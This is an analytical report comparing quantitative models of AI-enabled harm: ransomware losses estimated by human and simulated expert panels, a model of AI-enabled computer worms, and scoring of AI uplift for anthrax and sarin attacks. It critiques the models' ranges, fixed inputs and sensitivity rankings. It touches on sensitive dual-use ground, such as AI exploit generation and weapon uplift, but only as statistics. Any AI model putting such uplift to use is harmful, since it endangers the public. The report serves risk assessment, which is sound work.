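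| Factor | Most likely value, no AI | With saturated AI | Share of the rise | Share of the uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 10 | 18 | 33% | 31% |
| Attempts per group | 200 | 250 | 13% | 26% |
| Success probability | 6.4% | 14% | 45% | 33% |
| Damage (recovery cost) | $650,000 | $760,000 | 9% | 10% |

(The shares of the rise are a rough version of the attribution, worked out from the most likely values in the table. The modellers used averages.)

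Attempts account for about an eighth of the rise but a quarter of the uncertainty. Their share of the rise would matter more to a company deciding which AI abilities to restrict, and their share of the uncertainty would matter more to a statistical agency deciding what to count.

### Human and simulated experts

The nine human experts disagreed far more about quantities (the number of attackers, their attempts and the damage) than about probabilities. For quantities, the disagreement also grew as the benchmark task became harder. Murray and colleagues point out that this may be partly because probabilities cannot exceed 1, but the experts' discussion suggests that they also had real reasons to differ.

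On the number of attackers, some experts thought that the main barrier to joining a ransomware gang is winning the trust of people who already run one, rather than technical skill. LockBit, a well-known gang, asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. Others thought that newcomers could work alone, using old ransomware code that is freely available. On the number of attempts, all the experts could see how AI would automate slow technical work, but they found it hard to judge whether gangs would want to attack more often and attract more attention. On ransoms, sceptics argued that the victim's finances limit the payment, while others expected nastier threats to extract more money. A benchmark of coding puzzles gives experts very little evidence on any of these questions.

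The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average, and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities were often lower than the humans', by as much as 70%. If three factors that are multiplied together to estimate total losses were each 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. The two groups' estimates of the increase in risk sometimes differed by more than a factor of ten.

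Lower estimates alone would not change the ranking of uncertainties, because dividing every value for the number of attackers by three, for example, leaves the ratio between the top and bottom of its range the same. Narrower ranges would change the ranking, and the simulated experts also disagreed less with each other than the human experts did. The modellers suggest that the five roles may have been too similar to produce substantially different opinions.

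In the ransomware scenario, whether the number of attackers or success contributes most to the uncertainty depends on the range assumed for the number of attackers. The baseline range, which the modellers built from data, spans a factor of 40. When the simulated experts estimated the same number with the AI of 2025, their range spanned only a factor of 16, although they had seen the baseline and had an additional unknown to consider. There is no obvious reason why anyone would know the number of criminal groups better after AI has changed who can join them. With the 40-fold range restored, attackers would account for 40% of the uncertainty with the AI of 2025, just ahead of success at 37%, and for 49% at saturation. But the baseline range may itself be too wide, as explained above. With the ninefold range, success would lead even without AI, at 36%, followed by attackers at 27%.

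If people's ranges for all three quantities at saturation were instead one and a half times as wide on a logarithmic scale, they would span factors of about 44 for attackers, 31 for attempts and 8 for damage. Success would drop from first place to third, with 18% of the uncertainty, behind attackers at 38% and attempts at 32%. These widths are invented, but the comparison with human experts does suggest wider ranges.

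Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, repeated the ransomware study with simulated panels built on GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. (Fritz also co-authored the nine models.) The panels' estimates agreed with the human experts' on most quantities, and the largest differences were again in open-ended counts and long-range predictions. They traced one systematic gap to an ambiguous question and obtained consistent estimates after clarifying what it assumed. This matters for the sensitivity analysis because a wide range can come from a badly worded question as well as from ignorance about criminals, and a delta index does not distinguish between these causes.

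Lorenz and Fritz also tested simulated experts on quantities with known values, the success rates of AI systems on three security benchmarks. The best estimates were typically close, but the stated ranges contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. They warn against treating such ranges as calibrated confidence intervals. If the ranges in the nine models are too narrow by the same proportion for every factor, the ranking of factors still holds and only the total uncertainty is understated. But the number of attackers is probably harder to estimate than a benchmark score, so there is little reason to expect the proportion to be the same for every factor.

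The even ranking therefore looks more like a product of the estimator than a fact about cybercrime. One AI model playing five similar roles will tend to give ranges of similar width for every factor, which produce similar delta indices. This cannot be checked in the eight scenarios without human estimates. In the ninth, Murray and colleagues compared the two panels' total risk and the shape of its distribution, but did not report separate delta indices for the human panel. Adding them would be useful and take little extra work, since the human estimates already exist.

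The human and simulated experts also differed on how uncertainty changes as AI improves. The human experts' estimates of total losses had longer tails with better AI, but the simulated experts' estimates showed no such pattern. For small-firm ransomware, the ratio between the top and bottom of the simulated experts' 90% range fell from about 200 with the AI of 2025 to about 100 at saturation. The range still widened in dollars because all the values were higher. Murray and colleagues' statement that uncertainty rises with capability in nearly all the models refers to the spread in dollars.

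### Why espionage risk falls

According to the models, giving a leading state's top hacking unit the AI of 2025 would reduce the expected harm from its espionage. The simulated experts said that such AI would hinder highly skilled operators and might mislead them. All four factors fall only slightly, but the model multiplies them, so if each fell by 10%, total risk would fall by 34%.

This is a weak reason to expect less harm. A skilled unit can stop using a tool it finds unhelpful, and the simulated experts themselves predicted that an OC5 team would probably limit the friction. Misplaced trust in the tool could cause some harm before anyone noticed, but that seems unlikely to last long.

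The other cause is statistical. Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts often gave much narrower and more symmetrical ranges than those in the baseline. The average of a skewed distribution depends heavily on its upper tail, so trimming the tail lowers the average even if the median stays the same. For example, if a lognormal factor keeps the same median but its 90% range shrinks from 40-fold to 12-fold, its average falls by 29%. Someone reading only the averages would think AI had made the attackers less effective, when the estimated range had merely narrowed.

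The same two causes explain the fall for ransomware against large firms, where the simulated experts also lowered the expected ransom. These causes probably hold down the results for other scenarios too, without making them negative. In the OC2 and denial-of-service models, some factors fall while the total rises. Because the Shapley attribution uses averages, a factor can appear to reduce risk because its range became narrower. The attribution and the uncertainty are therefore less separate in practice than in principle.

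### Asking for the total instead

One critic, commenting on the models online, argued that if cybersecurity experts knew everything a new AI system could do, they would probably estimate the yearly damage better directly than by guessing the chance of each step and multiplying. Multiplication leaves out how people react. If attacks become very profitable, far more criminals will attempt them, and if losses mount, companies will spend more on defence. An expert who estimates the total directly can take such reactions into account, at least roughly.

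The modellers replied that experts find narrow questions easier to answer, and that older research on expert judgement tends to support breaking a question into parts. They also thought that people who give only a total may be picturing quite different attacks, and that a total alone would not show where the risk comes from. They conceded that the gain from easier questions might be lost when a simple model combines the answers, and that the model treats the factors as independent.

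The critic was also unconvinced by the argument that experts agree more easily on narrow questions. If experts agree about every step but disagree about the total, they must disagree with the model that calculates the total from the steps. Using only their answers about the steps would hide that disagreement, because the organisers chose the model.

The critic's method could not replace the ranking from the sensitivity analysis, because a total can't identify which factor is in dispute, as the epidemic forecasts showed. But the critic's examples are possible sources of uncertainty that the nine models leave out, so they have no delta index. Murray and colleagues hold defences fixed however good the AI becomes, because they expect attackers to adopt it faster than defenders. They also assume that attackers have full access to an AI system's dangerous abilities. If safeguards kept out nine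 attackers in ten, a model that included safeguards could give a much smaller increase in losses. Uncertainty over a missing factor of that size could outweigh the difference between the four factors in the models.

The modellers would like to ask experts to estimate both the total and the factors, then compare the results, but they have lacked the money and experts' time. If the experts' direct estimates of the total differed greatly from the product of their factor estimates, research on the model's structure would be more useful than research on any of its inputs.

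### How current the inputs are

The 2025 AI in these models is now out of date. The best system at the time solved 55% of the Cybench tasks its developer tested it on, up from 12.5% for the best-known AI model of May 2024. The best score on BountyBench was 12.5%. Current systems are much closer to the saturated level.

The saturated estimates are therefore more relevant today. Under them, success accounts for 33% of the uncertainty about small-firm ransomware instead of 45%, and attempts account for 26% instead of 16%. The benchmarks leave little room to model stronger AI systems, because once a system solves the hardest task, a far stronger one gets the same score and the same estimated risk.

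Knowing more about AI capability also narrows the simulated experts' estimate less than one might expect. The middle of their distribution for small-firm ransomware rises by a factor of 2.4, from about $125 million a year with the AI of 2025 to about $300 million a year at saturation, but the 90% range at saturation spans a factor of about 100. The human experts expected a much larger rise, so this comparison may understate the importance of capability.

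Attack rates also change quickly enough to make the baseline out of date. The figures that Murray and colleagues collected include a rise in active ransomware groups from 68 in 2023 to 95 in 2024, and a 47% rise in cyberattacks per organisation in the first quarter of 2025. Neither figure separates attacks that used AI from the rest. The second may not measure attempts as the model defines them, because the modellers suspect that such counts treat every phishing email or scan as an attack.

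Both rises are small compared with the modelled effect of AI. For small-firm ransomware, the most likely values imply about five times as many successful attacks with saturated AI as with none. A change that large should be visible in counts of reported breaches, but those counts combine attempts, success and reporting, so they could not show which factor had changed.

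## A 2026 model of AI-enabled computer worms

Damage per attack contributed least to the uncertainty about ransomware, but it matters much more for computer worms. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to the next, so the damage depends on how far it spreads. Only two worms since 2009 have caused $1 billion or more in damage by destroying data. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates how much the expected damage would grow if AI enabled many more people to make such worms. Damage is the largest source of uncertainty under the paper's published ranges, but only if one accepts its very narrow ranges for how willing states are to release a worm.

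### Capability, willingness and damage

The model sorts attackers into five classes by the most demanding operation they can mount on the OC scale. For each class it multiplies two probabilities:

pᵢ = capabilityᵢ × willingnessᵢ

Capability is the chance that an attacker in the class could make a data-destroying worm within a year. Willingness is the chance that at least one attacker in the class would release such a worm that year if able to. The expected damage from the first worm of the year is then

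[1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄)(1 − p₅)] × damage

where the square bracket is the chance that at least one class attacks. Halstead and Righetti stop at the first worm because it could change what follows, either by prompting better security or by inspiring imitators.

Capability has two parts. An attacker needs an exploit, code that takes advantage of a software flaw, that is powerful enough to spread through widely used software without any mistake by users. The attacker must then build a working worm around it. Halstead and Righetti consider the exploit the main bottleneck. Their best evidence is what followed the leak of US National Security Agency hacking tools in April 2017. By the end of June, North Korea had used the tools in the WannaCry worm and Russia had used them in the NotPetya worm, the two cases that cost at least a billion dollars each. No amateur managed the same in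 those months, so building the worm is probably not easy either.

| Attackers | Willingness, authors' 90% range | Willingness, experts' median | Willingness, superforecasters' median | Capability without better AI, authors' range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyists (OC1) | 98–100% | 90% | 99% | about 0% |
| Individual professionals (OC2) | 70–100% | 85% | 99% | about 0% |
| Teams of ten, such as criminal groups (OC3) | 2–5% | 60% | 90% | 0.1–5% |
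| Second-tier cyber states, such as North Korea (OC4) | 2–5% | 57% | 18% | 5–60% |
| Leading states (OC5) | 1–5% | 35% | 5% | 90–100% |

Halstead and Righetti argue for a damage range of $10 billion to $150 billion, but they use a lower bound of $1 billion when they apply the model to other people's answers.

Those answers come from a pilot survey that the authors ran with the Forecasting Research Institute. Of the 33 people they invited, 13 superforecasters and eight cybersecurity experts replied in July and August 2025. The medians in the table come from a second round in December and January, which drew 13 superforecasters but only four experts. Respondents read a 16-page summary that left out the authors' own estimates, which avoided the anchoring that may have affected the review of Righetti's epidemic model. However, respondents could not discuss their answers, and the authors had picked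 experts who were easy to reach.

### How the scenario reaches billions of dollars

The AI scenario assumes that a study finds the best AI models enable a quarter of individual professional hackers to develop the key exploits within three months. It also assumes that anyone can download these models and that they have no safeguards. Halstead and Righetti estimate that expected damage from the first worm would then rise by roughly $1–10 billion a year.

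In the model's central estimates, leading states have about a 2.9% chance of releasing a worm in a given year without better AI, second-tier states have a 1.3% chance, and everyone else has almost none. The total is about 4%, lower than the 12% that two worms in 17 years would suggest, but both worms followed the same leak, so they are closer to one event than two. If a worm causes $39 billion in damage, the middle of the damage range on a logarithmic scale, the expected loss is $1.6 billion a year.

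If AI helps only with the exploit, the professionals' chance becomes 25% × 8% × 85%, or 1.7%, where 8% is Halstead and Righetti's estimate of the share who could do the remaining work. That adds only $0.6 billion a year in damage. If AI also raised the 8% to 50%, the same hackers would add almost $4 billion. Halstead and Righetti think an AI system good at exploits would probably be good at the remaining work too, since both draw on general coding ability. A company that tested only for exploits would miss a factor that changes the added damage sixfold.

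### Which inputs cause the spread

Halstead and Righetti say the evidence is particularly poor for two inputs, willingness and worst-case damage, but they publish no sensitivity analysis. They did test different shapes for the probability distributions, which typically changed the median result by less than 20%. The log-variance shares below are this report's calculation from their ranges.

| Attackers | Willingness | Capability | Damage |
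|---|---|---|---|
| Leading states | 26% | under 1% | 74% |
| Second-tier cyber states | 6% | 43% | 51% |
| Teams of ten | 4% | 65% | 31% |
| Individual professionals, AI scenario | 1% | 55% | 45% |

(Damage runs from $10 billion to $150 billion. In the last row, capability covers only the work after the exploit, with a range of 1–20%, because the scenario fixes the first part at 25%.)

When the classes are combined without better AI, damage accounts for about 80% of the uncertainty, willingness for 14% and capability for 6%. If the damage range started at $1 billion, damage would account for more than 90%.

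The share for willingness among individual hackers is tiny partly because willingness is defined as the chance that at least one of them is willing. That chance is close to 100% whether ten or a thousand of the world's roughly one million hobbyists would release a worm. The number of willing people matters, however, once AI makes some of them capable. If each had an independent 2% chance of being able to build a worm, the chance that at least one could would be 18% with ten willing people and nearly 100% with a thousand. The model cannot capture this because it assumes that either all members of a class are capable or none are. Halstead and Righetti acknowledge that a separate parameter for the number of attackers might have been better.

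Individual hackers released between four and nine destructive worms from 1998 to 2005, about one a year, at a time when a worm could take as little as two weeks to write. That rate suggests that few people were willing to release such worms, though the count includes only worms that spread widely.

### Two worms behind the damage estimate

Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost $1–4 billion and NotPetya around $10 billion. If WannaCry cost $1 billion, their combined cost averages $650 million a year from 2009 to 2025. Without NotPetya, the average would be $60 million.

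The NotPetya figure in turn depends mostly on one study, by Crosignani and colleagues, which added $1.8 billion of losses at eight companies to $7.3 billion among their customers. The study omits Ukraine, where three quarters of the infections occurred, and it may count sales that moved to competitors as losses. A rougher estimate, based on a Ukrainian minister's claim about lost GDP, is only $2.6 billion. WannaCry is not an independent check, because its upper estimate uses NotPetya's cost per infected computer and its lower one scales up a study of English hospitals.

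Damage estimates for older worms are even less useful. At a single congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

Halstead and Righetti set the top of the damage range at about $150 billion, guided by scenarios from the insurer Lloyd's rather than by the damage from a real worm. Those scenarios cost between $85 billion and $193 billion and assumed about $2,600 of damage per infected computer, compared with about $17,000 for NotPetya. WannaCry and NotPetya could both have spread much further, since a researcher found a way to halt WannaCry after seven hours and NotPetya's makers were targeting Ukraine. Simple extrapolations to a worst case gave anything from $6 billion to more than $3 trillion. Halstead and Righetti thought the higher figures implausible, because defenders would react and a company that has already shut down loses little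 more when its remaining computers fail.

The low end of the range is therefore based on one actual event, and the high end on one insurer's hypothetical scenario. More research on past worms could make the low end more certain, but the high end depends on how well current defences would contain a worm that nobody has yet seen, and it may also depend on the type of worm. Scientific American's *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns* describes a laboratory prototype that adapts as it spreads, a type the model leaves out.

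### Criminals, states and the loss of control

According to the paper, more capable attackers are less willing to release a worm. A worm is a poor way for criminals to earn money because they cannot choose its victims. It may infect computers in the country that shelters them, and it leaves them with thousands of small ransoms to negotiate. The Ukrainian group behind Conficker, a 2008 worm that infected about ten million machines, never used it for a major attack because it had attracted too much attention. Russia rarely prosecutes its cybercriminals, but it arrested members of one gang after their attack on a US fuel pipeline caused a diplomatic incident. Terrorist groups might not mind losing control, but none is known to have released a worm of this kind.

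States have other reasons not to release worms. NotPetya spread back to Russian companies, and Russia has not released a similar worm since. A government can instead use a rare exploit for espionage, which other governments largely tolerate. North Korea has less to fear from a worm spreading back to it, because little of its infrastructure is online. But WannaCry's payment accounts received only about $250,000, while North Korea stole up to $1.5 billion from one cryptocurrency exchange in 2025.

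War could change these calculations. Halstead and Righetti combine forecasts of a 0.4–4% yearly chance of war between leading states with a 20–50% chance that one of them would then use a worm, which gives a 0.1–2% yearly chance of wartime use. Unlike the radicalisation rates in the epidemic model, willingness to use a worm in war depends on a few governments and could change within weeks.

The model's ranges look too narrow for so little evidence. The range for leading states starts from one case in 26 years, NotPetya, or about 4% a year. But a single event in 26 years is statistically compatible with a constant yearly rate anywhere from 0.2% to 18%. If that range replaced the model's 1–5%, willingness would account for 74% of the uncertainty about leading states and damage for 26%, the reverse of the earlier result. Knowledge of states' incentives justifies some narrowing, though probably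 not this much, and the paper reports low confidence.

The survey also shows clearly more disagreement about attackers' willingness than about their capability, though four experts are a very small sample. For teams of ten, the model's willingness estimate of 2–5% is far below the medians of both groups of respondents. Replacing it with the experts' medians, while keeping the model's capability estimates, raises the yearly chance of a worm from 4% to 46%. Replacing only the capability estimates with the experts' lowers it to 3%. The superforecasters' medians give 12% when substituted for willingness and 6% when substituted for capability.

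### Direct forecasts

The first round of the survey also asked for the total risk in 2026, without breaking it into factors.

| Median forecast | Without better AI | AI scenario | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worm causing at least $10 billion, experts | 12% | 41% | 3.5 |
| The same, superforecasters | 5% | 15% | 3 |
| Expected damage from all worms, experts | $15 billion | $67 billion | 4.5 |
| The same, superforecasters | $10 billion | $33 billion | 3.3 |

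(The 12% and 5% follow from the reported increases.)

The two groups agree fairly well on the ratio, in which much of the uncertainty about damage cancels out. The dollar figures are less convincing. Halstead and Righetti call the baseline totals implausible because they are about ten times the historical average. Much of the excess may come from a small chance of very large losses. The median superforecaster gave a 0.1% chance to losses between $1 trillion and $10 trillion, and if such a loss came to $3 trillion, that chance alone would add $3 billion to expected annual losses.

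With both kinds of answer, the direct estimates can be compared with those implied by the separate factors, as Murray and colleagues wanted to do for their cyber models. Multiplying the experts' medians for capability and willingness gives a 38% chance of a worm without better AI. If damage is lognormal with a 90% range of $1 billion to $150 billion, a little over half of worms would cause at least $10 billion. The factors therefore imply about a 21% chance of a worm that damaging, while the experts' direct estimate was 12%. For the superforecasters, the factors imply 14% and the direct estimate was 5%. The comparison is rough because it multiplies medians and because the experts in the two rounds were not all the same people. But in both groups the factors give a risk about two or three times as high, which may mean that people find a willing attacker easier to imagine than an actual attack.

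### Vulnerabilities found and exploited since the survey

The median respondents expected AI to reach the scenario's level around 2030 or later. In April 2026 Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos, which found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. An earlier Claude model had produced a working exploit for a set of Firefox flaws twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos did so 181 times. Anthropic at first gave only about 150 vetted organisations access to Mythos. Halstead and Righetti found no published Mythos exploit that met all their criteria, but they could not rule out that a freely downloadable version without safeguards would fulfil the scenario. The timing forecasts now look too late, while the estimates of willingness and damage have not had a comparable test.

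AI is clearly increasing the number of known software flaws. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that the earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found more than 500 serious flaws in open-source software. But this increase alone doesn't show whether capability or willingness limits attackers.

Suppose that the number of recorded flaws doubled in a year and attackers exploited the same share of them as before, and therefore twice as many. If willingness were the only limit on attackers, the number they exploited would stay the same and the share would halve. A steady share would therefore give some reason to think that capability had been limiting attackers, although AI might also have made them faster in other ways.

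Even then, such a count would be much weaker evidence about worms. Very few flaws could support a worm, and the count would exclude any that attackers had found and kept secret. It would also include many that defenders found first, and whether those discoveries reduce the risk depends on how quickly users install the patches. Halstead and Righetti consider it plausible that users install 90% of patches to widely used software within two weeks to three months. AI seems less able to shorten this delay than the time it takes to write exploits. In one test, Mythos produced trial exploits for 18 of 21 recently disclosed Windows flaws, the first within 31 minutes of the patch's release. Halstead and Righetti therefore expect such models to raise the risk in the first few months, with an unclear effect after that. The worm model assumes no benefit to defence.

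A count of the rare exploits that a worm needs is more relevant. Halstead and Righetti searched a Google database for them with the help of an AI model. Their preliminary analysis identified four that attackers had used between 2020 and 2024, and five in 2025. States and commercial spyware firms had developed these exploits, mostly for surveillance, and none led to a worm like NotPetya. Those groups seem to have been unwilling to release one. Halstead and Righetti traced none of the nine exploits to an individual amateur, which suggests that the people most willing to release a worm still lacked the capability.

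## Models that estimate only the attacker's chance of success

The worm model gives attackers' willingness a narrow range, but two models of biological and chemical attacks don't vary it at all. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* leaves the number of attacks blank, and Kim and Potluri (2025), in *Monte Carlo Expected Threat (MOCET) Scoring*, fix it at 30 a year. Both models focus on whether an attack would work, which makes them useful for comparing AI systems. They cannot show that AI uplift is the main uncertainty in expected deaths, because they never vary the competing inputs.

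### A formula with two blanks

The first paper, from July 2026, tries to turn the differing danger thresholds of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI into a common minimum. Its formula for biological attacks is

risk = N × P × H

where N is the number of attacks per year, P is the chance that an attacker completes the whole chain of stages, and H is the casualties from one success. The chain has six stages:

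P = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₆

Each p is the chance that an attacker who has passed all the earlier stages also passes this one. At two stages the attacker has a choice of routes, so p is the chance that at least one works. The probabilities also depend on the type of attacker, since a team skilled enough for one stage is more likely to manage the next.

The authors model only P, the attacker's chance of success. They give N and H no values, so the formula produces no death toll. They propose a future trigger for stricter safeguards. Experts would estimate AI's effect on each stage of an attack, which they have not yet done, and a simulation would combine their answers. The trigger would fire if P with AI, divided by P without it, exceeded a limit such as 2 at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. N and H cancel out of this ratio, so the trigger doesn't need them. The increase in P would have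 to come from the stages that stop most attackers today, which demand materials and hands-on skill more than information.

Uncertainty about AI uplift makes such a rule stricter. If the uncertainty around the 1.4-fold effect in the laboratory trial with novices is lognormal, its 90th percentile is about 2.1, just over the limit. A trial four times as large with the same central estimate would bring the figure down to about 1.7. (This is only an illustration, because the trial covered laboratory work and not the whole chain.)

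### Simulated attempts weighted by casualties

Kim and Potluri, of Johns Hopkins University, score the instructions that an AI system gives to an untrained person trying to make a weapon. They split the instructions into steps and multiply the steps' chances of success:

E[Y] = p₁^n₁ × p₂^n₂ × … × pₘ^nₘ

where nⱼ is the number of steps of type j and pⱼ is the chance of passing each one. The two scores are

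MOCET = (1/N) Σ W(Yᵢ) E[Yᵢ]

cumulative MOCET = incidents per year × MOCET

N is the number of simulated attempts and W is the number of casualties from a success, so the first score is expected casualties per incident and the second is expected casualties per year. To estimate each step's chance of success, a program finds the 20 most similarly worded entries in a set of past results and averages their success rates. Kim and Potluri tested this method on exam-style questions, where it gave higher predictions for right answers than for wrong ones. This test does not show that the method can predict whether a laboratory step works.

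They tried the method on a small, freely downloadable AI model with weakened safeguards, and asked two raters with doctoral-level training to judge the same instructions.

| | Anthrax | Sarin |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success, estimated by the program | 1.18% | 0.82% |
| Chance of success, according to the raters | 16.5% | 0.5% |
| Casualties per event (fixed) | 49.6 | 2,315 |
| Score per incident | 0.58 | 18.94 |
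| Incidents per year (fixed) | 30 | 30 |
| Score per year | 17.5 | 568 |

(Casualties include the injured.)

Sarin has the lower chance of success but a score more than 30 times as high, entirely because of the fixed casualty figure. That figure is an average over five events since 1975 that together killed more than 1,875 people. The 1995 Tokyo subway attack, the best-known sarin attack by a non-state group, killed about a dozen people, so most of the deaths must come from other attacks, probably by governments. Such an average is a poor guide to what an untrained individual could do.

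The success estimates are also uncertain. The raters put the chance for anthrax 14 times higher than the program did, and their figures would give anthrax and sarin similar scores, about 8 and 12. Kim and Potluri report that a deviation of roughly 10% in step probabilities produces only a 1% error in the score, but their derivation assumes that some steps are easier than average and others harder, so the deviations largely cancel. If every estimate in a ten-step chain is 10% too high, the calculated chance of success is 2.6 times its correct value.

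The 30 incidents a year are mass shootings. *Active Shooter Incidents in the United States in 2016 and 2017* (2018), by the FBI and the police training centre ALERRT, counts 50 over the two years, and Security Magazine's *FBI Data Says Active Shooter Incidents are Rising* (2018) reports 20 in 2016 and 30 in 2017. Using the 2016 count would have cut the yearly scores by a third. A larger problem is that few people who shoot strangers would try to make a chemical or biological weapon. At the rate of publicly known US ricin incidents, about 0.3 a year, the yearly score for sarin would be 6 instead of 568. The score of 568 also depends on all 30 attackers choosing sarin and following the AI system's instructions.

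Kim and Potluri compare the score per incident with an average of 18.86 casualties per shooting. That average depends heavily on one attack, at a Las Vegas music festival, which accounts for 547 of the 943 casualties. Without it, the average is about 8.

Kim and Potluri call their scores order-of-magnitude estimates. They conclude from the non-zero scores that such AI models can meaningfully lower the barriers to an attack, but this doesn't follow. Any product of non-zero probabilities is above zero, and they did not score an attacker without AI for comparison.

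### Why modellers concentrate on success

The best argument for estimating only the attacker's chance of success is that a company can test how its AI system changes people's chances and add safeguards if they rise too much. The company can't learn how many people want to start an epidemic by testing its AI system, and it has little influence over that number.

Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, add that total risk is hard to estimate because catastrophes are rare and the evidence about them is thin, but that comparing risk with a baseline can still be meaningful. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, similarly think estimates of total risk are too unreliable to decide a release, although they prefer limits on total risk in principle. They recommend that companies use risk estimates to help choose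 capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* follows this advice.

The Federal Emergency Management Agency set a precedent in US security grants. According to the National Research Council's *Review of the Department of Homeland Security's Approach to Risk Analysis* (2010), the agency cut the weight of threat in some of its grant formulas from 0.20 to 0.10 so that priorities would depend less on assumptions about attackers. This made the priorities more stable but did not reduce the uncertainty about attackers.

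Success is also harder to measure than the argument implies. Nobody has observed the full biological chain, and the thresholds paper found no independently validated biological evaluation that covers the whole chain and still has room for higher scores. The closest are Anthropic's trials with experts, in which Claude Opus 4.5 raised the scores of participants' protocols 1.97-fold. The samples were small, the results came without confidence intervals, and a protocol with twice the score is not necessarily twice as likely to work.

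Even in cybersecurity, where testing is easier, the same paper gives two estimates of one success rate that differ sevenfold. Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a corporate network in six of ten attempts, or 60%, but multiplying the chances of success in each phase gives 8.4%. The 60% figure is also imprecise, because six successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 26% to 88%.

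### What the fixed inputs hide

An input held constant has no variance, so its Sobol index is zero no matter how uncertain the real quantity is. If the chance of success is the only input that varies, it accounts for 100% of the model's uncertainty by construction. Neither paper reports a Sobol or delta index for its biological or chemical model, and such an index would not measure the effect of uncertainty about intent or attempts.

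The cyber half of the thresholds paper shows how much this can matter, because it estimates all three factors. It starts from global cybercrime losses of about $500 billion a year, with a 90% range from $100 billion to $1 trillion, and divides them among ten kinds of attack. It then estimates how much harm additional attacks would cause if anyone could use an AI system as capable as Mythos Preview.

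| Input changed | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on the simulated network | 0% | 20% | 60% |
| Added harm per year | $49.9 billion | $55.9 billion | $67.9 billion |
| Global losses without AI | $100 billion | $500 billion | $1 trillion |
| Added harm per year | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |

Tripling the measured success rate from 20% to 60% raises the total by about a fifth, while varying the estimate of global losses across its range changes the total tenfold. The measured rate has little influence because nearly three quarters of the total comes from common attacks such as phishing, whose success rates the authors assumed. They acknowledge that this split is a modelling choice.

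The calculation also understates how much the success rate matters, because it counts only the additional attempts that AI makes possible. If AI also helped the sophisticated criminals who already attack large companies, raising their success rate from 50% to 60%, that would add another $30 billion a year, bringing the total to about $98 billion. The success rate would then matter more, though still less than global losses.

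These comparisons vary one input at a time, and the authors have not yet run a Monte Carlo simulation. The comparisons also don't show whether the number of attacks or the damage matters more, because global losses combine the two. The authors qualitatively rate both global losses and the effect of restricting access to an AI system as highly important to their conclusions.

Fixing the number of attempts also assumes that people would not respond when attacks become easier. The National Research Council committee concluded that multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequences is not an adequate way to calculate terrorism risk, because each factor can influence the others. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* grades AI-assisted planning as "likely or probable" to raise both the attempt rate and the success rate. The thresholds paper acknowledges that, for cyberattacks, AI systems that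 work on their own could let one person launch far more attacks than one would expect from the number of attackers.

### When success doubles and attempts are uncertain by a factor of 100

Suppose AI raises an attempt's chance of success from 1% to 2% and each success kills 100,000 people. The number of attempts could range from one a decade to ten a year.

| Attempts per year | Expected deaths without AI | Expected deaths with AI | Deaths added | Ratio |
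|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 200 | 100 | 2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,000 | 2 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 |

The ratio is exact, but the number of deaths that AI adds is uncertain by a factor of 100. Letting the uplift vary, for example from 1.5-fold to threefold, hardly changes this. If both ranges are 90% intervals, the number of attempts accounts for 98% of the log-variance of deaths with AI, and uplift for 2%. A modeller who fixed attempts at one a year would attribute all of the uncertainty to uplift.

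If doubling an attacker's chance of success also led to 50% more attempts, total risk would triple, but a test that measures only the chance of success would still show a doubling.

### Which decisions need the total

The ratio is enough for choosing between two AI systems, or between two ways of weakening the help a system gives, if the same people would attack in the same numbers and with the same weapons. A company that sees success rates double can also treat this as a warning and order more tests or stronger safeguards without knowing how many attackers there are. But a success rate per attempt would miss the benefit of a safeguard that only keeps people from using the system, because anyone who got past it would receive equally good instructions.

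The estimated increase in risk also depends on the baseline. If each new AI system raises the risk by 20% over the one before, each increase looks modest, but ten releases raise the risk sixfold. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about specifying whether they compare a new model with a world without modern AI or with the riskiest models already available. Measuring every release against the same pre-AI baseline would show the total increase, and it still wouldn't require an estimate of the number of attempts, as long as that number stayed the same.

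Deciding whether a risk is acceptable requires an estimate of the total risk. Koessler and colleagues report that, for nuclear plants in the UK, a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. A risk that doubled from one in ten million to one in five million would still be broadly acceptable, while one that doubled from one in 15,000 to one in 7,500 would become unacceptable. AI companies seldom set limits of this kind. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance in terms that outsiders can verify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that the capability thresholds companies use instead often neglect the threat landscape, including who might attack.

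Comparing biological with cyber risks also requires estimates of total harm, as does weighing the harm from an AI system against its benefits. For some spending decisions, a rough estimate is enough. Break-even analysis, which the IADC Lexicon's *Break-even Analysis* describes as a technique from homeland security, finds the lowest threat at which a security measure is worth its cost. In the example above, each attempt with AI adds an expected 1,000 deaths. Suppose that a safeguard removes this uplift completely, costs $1 billion a year, and must prevent one death for every $10 million spent. It then has to prevent 100 deaths a year, which it does if there are 0.1 attempts a year. That is the bottom of the range, so the safeguard is justified without a better estimate of attempts. If it cost $10 billion a year, the break-even point would be one attempt a year, in the middle of the range,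 and the decision would depend on the number of attempts.

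## How the ranking changes between novices, experts and states

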